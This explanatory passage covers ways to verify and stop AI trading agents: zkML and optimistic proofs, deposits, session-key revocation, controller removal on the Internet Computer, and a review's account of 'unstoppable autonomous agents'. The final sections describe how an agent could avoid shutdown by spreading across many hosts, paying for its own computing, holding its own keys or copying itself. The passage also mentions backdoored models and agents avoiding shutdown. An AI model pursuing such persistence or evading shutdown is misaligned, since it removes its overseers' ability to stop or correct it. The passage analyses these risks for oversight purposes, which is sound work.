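Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) works in four steps:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, such as their hash, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. The operator runs the model on an input x and gets an output y.
3. The operator calculates a short proof that y = f(x), where f is the committed model.
4. A contract checks the proof and acts on y only if the proof is valid.

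The contract doesn't have to rely on the operator or the hardware, but producing the proof is very slow. Among the best results in the survey by Xia and colleagues, proving a full run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) took just under 15 minutes. Another system needed 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 40-token order takes 100 minutes, and proving 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes almost 42 hours.

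Proofs are much more practical for small models. For the image-recognition network VGG-16, the proving time has fallen from 88.3 seconds in an early system to 2.2 seconds. Alice could use a proof for a small model that estimates the risk of a trade, but a proof would hardly be practical for the language model that plans the trade. Most systems prove a version of the model with rounded numbers, whose output can differ from the original's.

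#### Challenges

Like Ethereum with results from Arbitrum One and Base, optimistic machine learning (opML) accepts a result unless somebody successfully challenges it:

1. The operator posts the result and a deposit. A challenge period begins.
2. Anyone with the same model and input can repeat the computation. If the result is different, they post their own, also with a deposit.
3. Both sides commit to a record of every step. The contract compares their states at the midpoint. If these match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise in the first.
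4. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains. It carries out that step itself, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

Even a trillion steps need only about 40 rounds, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Xia and colleagues report that opML has worked for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary PCs without graphics processors. Like replication, opML requires honest computers to get the same result.

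The guarantee depends on somebody checking. Suppose a dishonest operator gains G if nobody challenges a false result, loses a deposit B if somebody does, and faces a challenge with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay if:

(1 − p) · G < p · B

For a gain of 500 USDC, the deposit must exceed 500 USDC if half of all false results are challenged, and 4,500 USDC if only a tenth are.

The swap also has to wait until the challenge period ends, and the price may move before then. Alice's account could make the swap immediately and compensate her from the deposit if a challenge succeeds, but then the deposit has to cover her loss as well.

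Allen and colleagues also describe statistical proofs, which check a random sample of the model's internal calculations and add only milliseconds. These proofs can catch a provider that has substituted another model, but don't yet protect against a provider that fabricates the whole calculation.

| Method | What it shows | Cost or delay | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The attested code produced the order | Under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters | The chip maker and everyone with physical access |
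| Replication | A quorum of operators got the same result | One full run per operator | Too few dishonest operators to form a quorum |
| zkML | The committed model gives this output for this input | 150 seconds per token for 8 billion parameters | Cryptography |
| opML | Nobody successfully challenged the result | The challenge period | At least one honest checker |

None of these methods shows that a decision was wise or that Alice wanted it. The model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour added during training. Allen and colleagues say that there is no generally effective way to find backdoors, even with access to all the model's parameters.

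### Who can stop a hosted agent

Revoking a session key stops an agent's access to an account but does not stop the agent's program. Several parties may be able to stop the program.

| Who | How they can stop the program | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the administrative key | Shut it down or replace its code | The holder loses the key, or a thief gets it |
| Hosts | Switch off their machines | Other hosts may continue |
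| Whoever pays for the computing | Stop paying | Prepaid time may last for weeks, or somebody else may pay |
| Model provider or another service | Close the agent's account | The agent may switch to another provider |

To stop an agent completely, its owner normally needs to shut down its program and revoke its session key. If the owner only shuts down the program, anyone with a copy of the key can still trade. If the owner only revokes the key, the program can still send messages or use other accounts. Token freezes and chain halts can also block an agent's payments, but they don't stop its program.

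An agent's key may exist only in an enclave and control an account of the agent's own. If the host then switches off the machine and nobody has arranged a backup or recovery method, the money in that account is lost. Alice doesn't have this problem, because her master key still works.

#### When the last controller leaves

The Internet Computer, a blockchain that hosts whole programs, explicitly lists each program's controllers, who can replace its code, stop it or delete it. Many programs run on groups of 13 nodes. Tolerating f faulty nodes requires 3f + 1 nodes in total, so a group of 13 can tolerate four. The nodes can also sign Ethereum transactions together, so a program there could hold the session key for Alice's account.

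Suppose Alice is the program's only controller and removes herself from the list. Only controllers can change the list, so nobody can add a new controller. Outsiders who use the program benefit because they know nobody can quietly change its rules. But Alice can no longer fix a bug or stop the program if somebody hijacks it.

She can still revoke the session key in her Ethereum account. The program then keeps running but can no longer move her USDC. If the program held money in its own account instead, there would be no owner's key to stop it from spending.

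The program also pays for its computing from a prepaid balance. If it has the equivalent of 60 USDC and uses 2 USDC a day, it can run for at most 30 days. The network freezes a program whose balance gets too low and eventually deletes its code and data. But anyone can top up the balance, so Alice can't end the program by refusing to pay if somebody else keeps funding it.

Holders of the network's governance token can also vote to remove a program's code, even if the program has no controllers. Five of the 13 nodes could stop the program by going offline, but this would halt every other program in the group. A program can therefore still be stopped after its last controller is removed, but the decision is left to people who may not know that the program exists, or may not agree that it is harmful.

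### "Unstoppable autonomous agents"

The IC3 review, published in June 2026, uses this term for autonomous agents that nobody can shut down. They may have access to cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Allen and colleagues write that somebody could deploy such an agent to persist, perhaps with malicious intent, or that an agent built for ordinary work could escape its restrictions and copy itself. A 2025 position paper, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, had already called for more technical research on preventing harm from agents with such access.

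The review's evidence is mostly about what AI models can do. The length of the tasks that leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have created working copies of themselves on the same machine, and Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited unknown software flaws. The review also argues that agents with very different goals may all benefit from gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

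Allen and colleagues write, however, that models cannot yet copy themselves onto outside computers. They cite tests in which models managed many of the separate tasks but not the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity checks. Those tests date from April 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. The review's discussion of these agents cites no case in which people tried to shut one down and failed.

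It doesn't propose a specific safeguard either, and lists how to detect and stop such an agent on decentralised infrastructure as an open research question. For agents in general, it recommends spending caps, transaction rate limits, and circuit breakers. Somebody has to build these into the account or service beforehand. They don't restrain an agent that holds the private key of an ordinary account, except when it uses a service with its own limits.

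The main objection is that an agent without an owner still needs computers, a model and money. In a chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues similarly argue that a wallet lets an agent pay automatically but doesn't free it from the people who run its servers. Running a capable language model also takes expensive hardware, which limits the number of possible hosts.

The objection is right that someone could stop such an agent, but that doesn't mean anyone would. A company that is the agent's only host can shut it down alone, but if many hosts in different countries run copies, most of them may have to act, and each may know only that a customer is paying. An agent that earns money, or receives it from supporters, can keep paying its hosts. "Unstoppable" is therefore best understood as a matter of degree, which depends on how many parties would have to cooperate and how quickly they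 could find out that they should.

Allen and colleagues note that US financial rules for cryptocurrency apply mainly to businesses that exchange or administer it, not to people who use their own wallets. If an agent holds its own keys and no human directs its payments, it is unclear whom a regulator could order to stop the agent.
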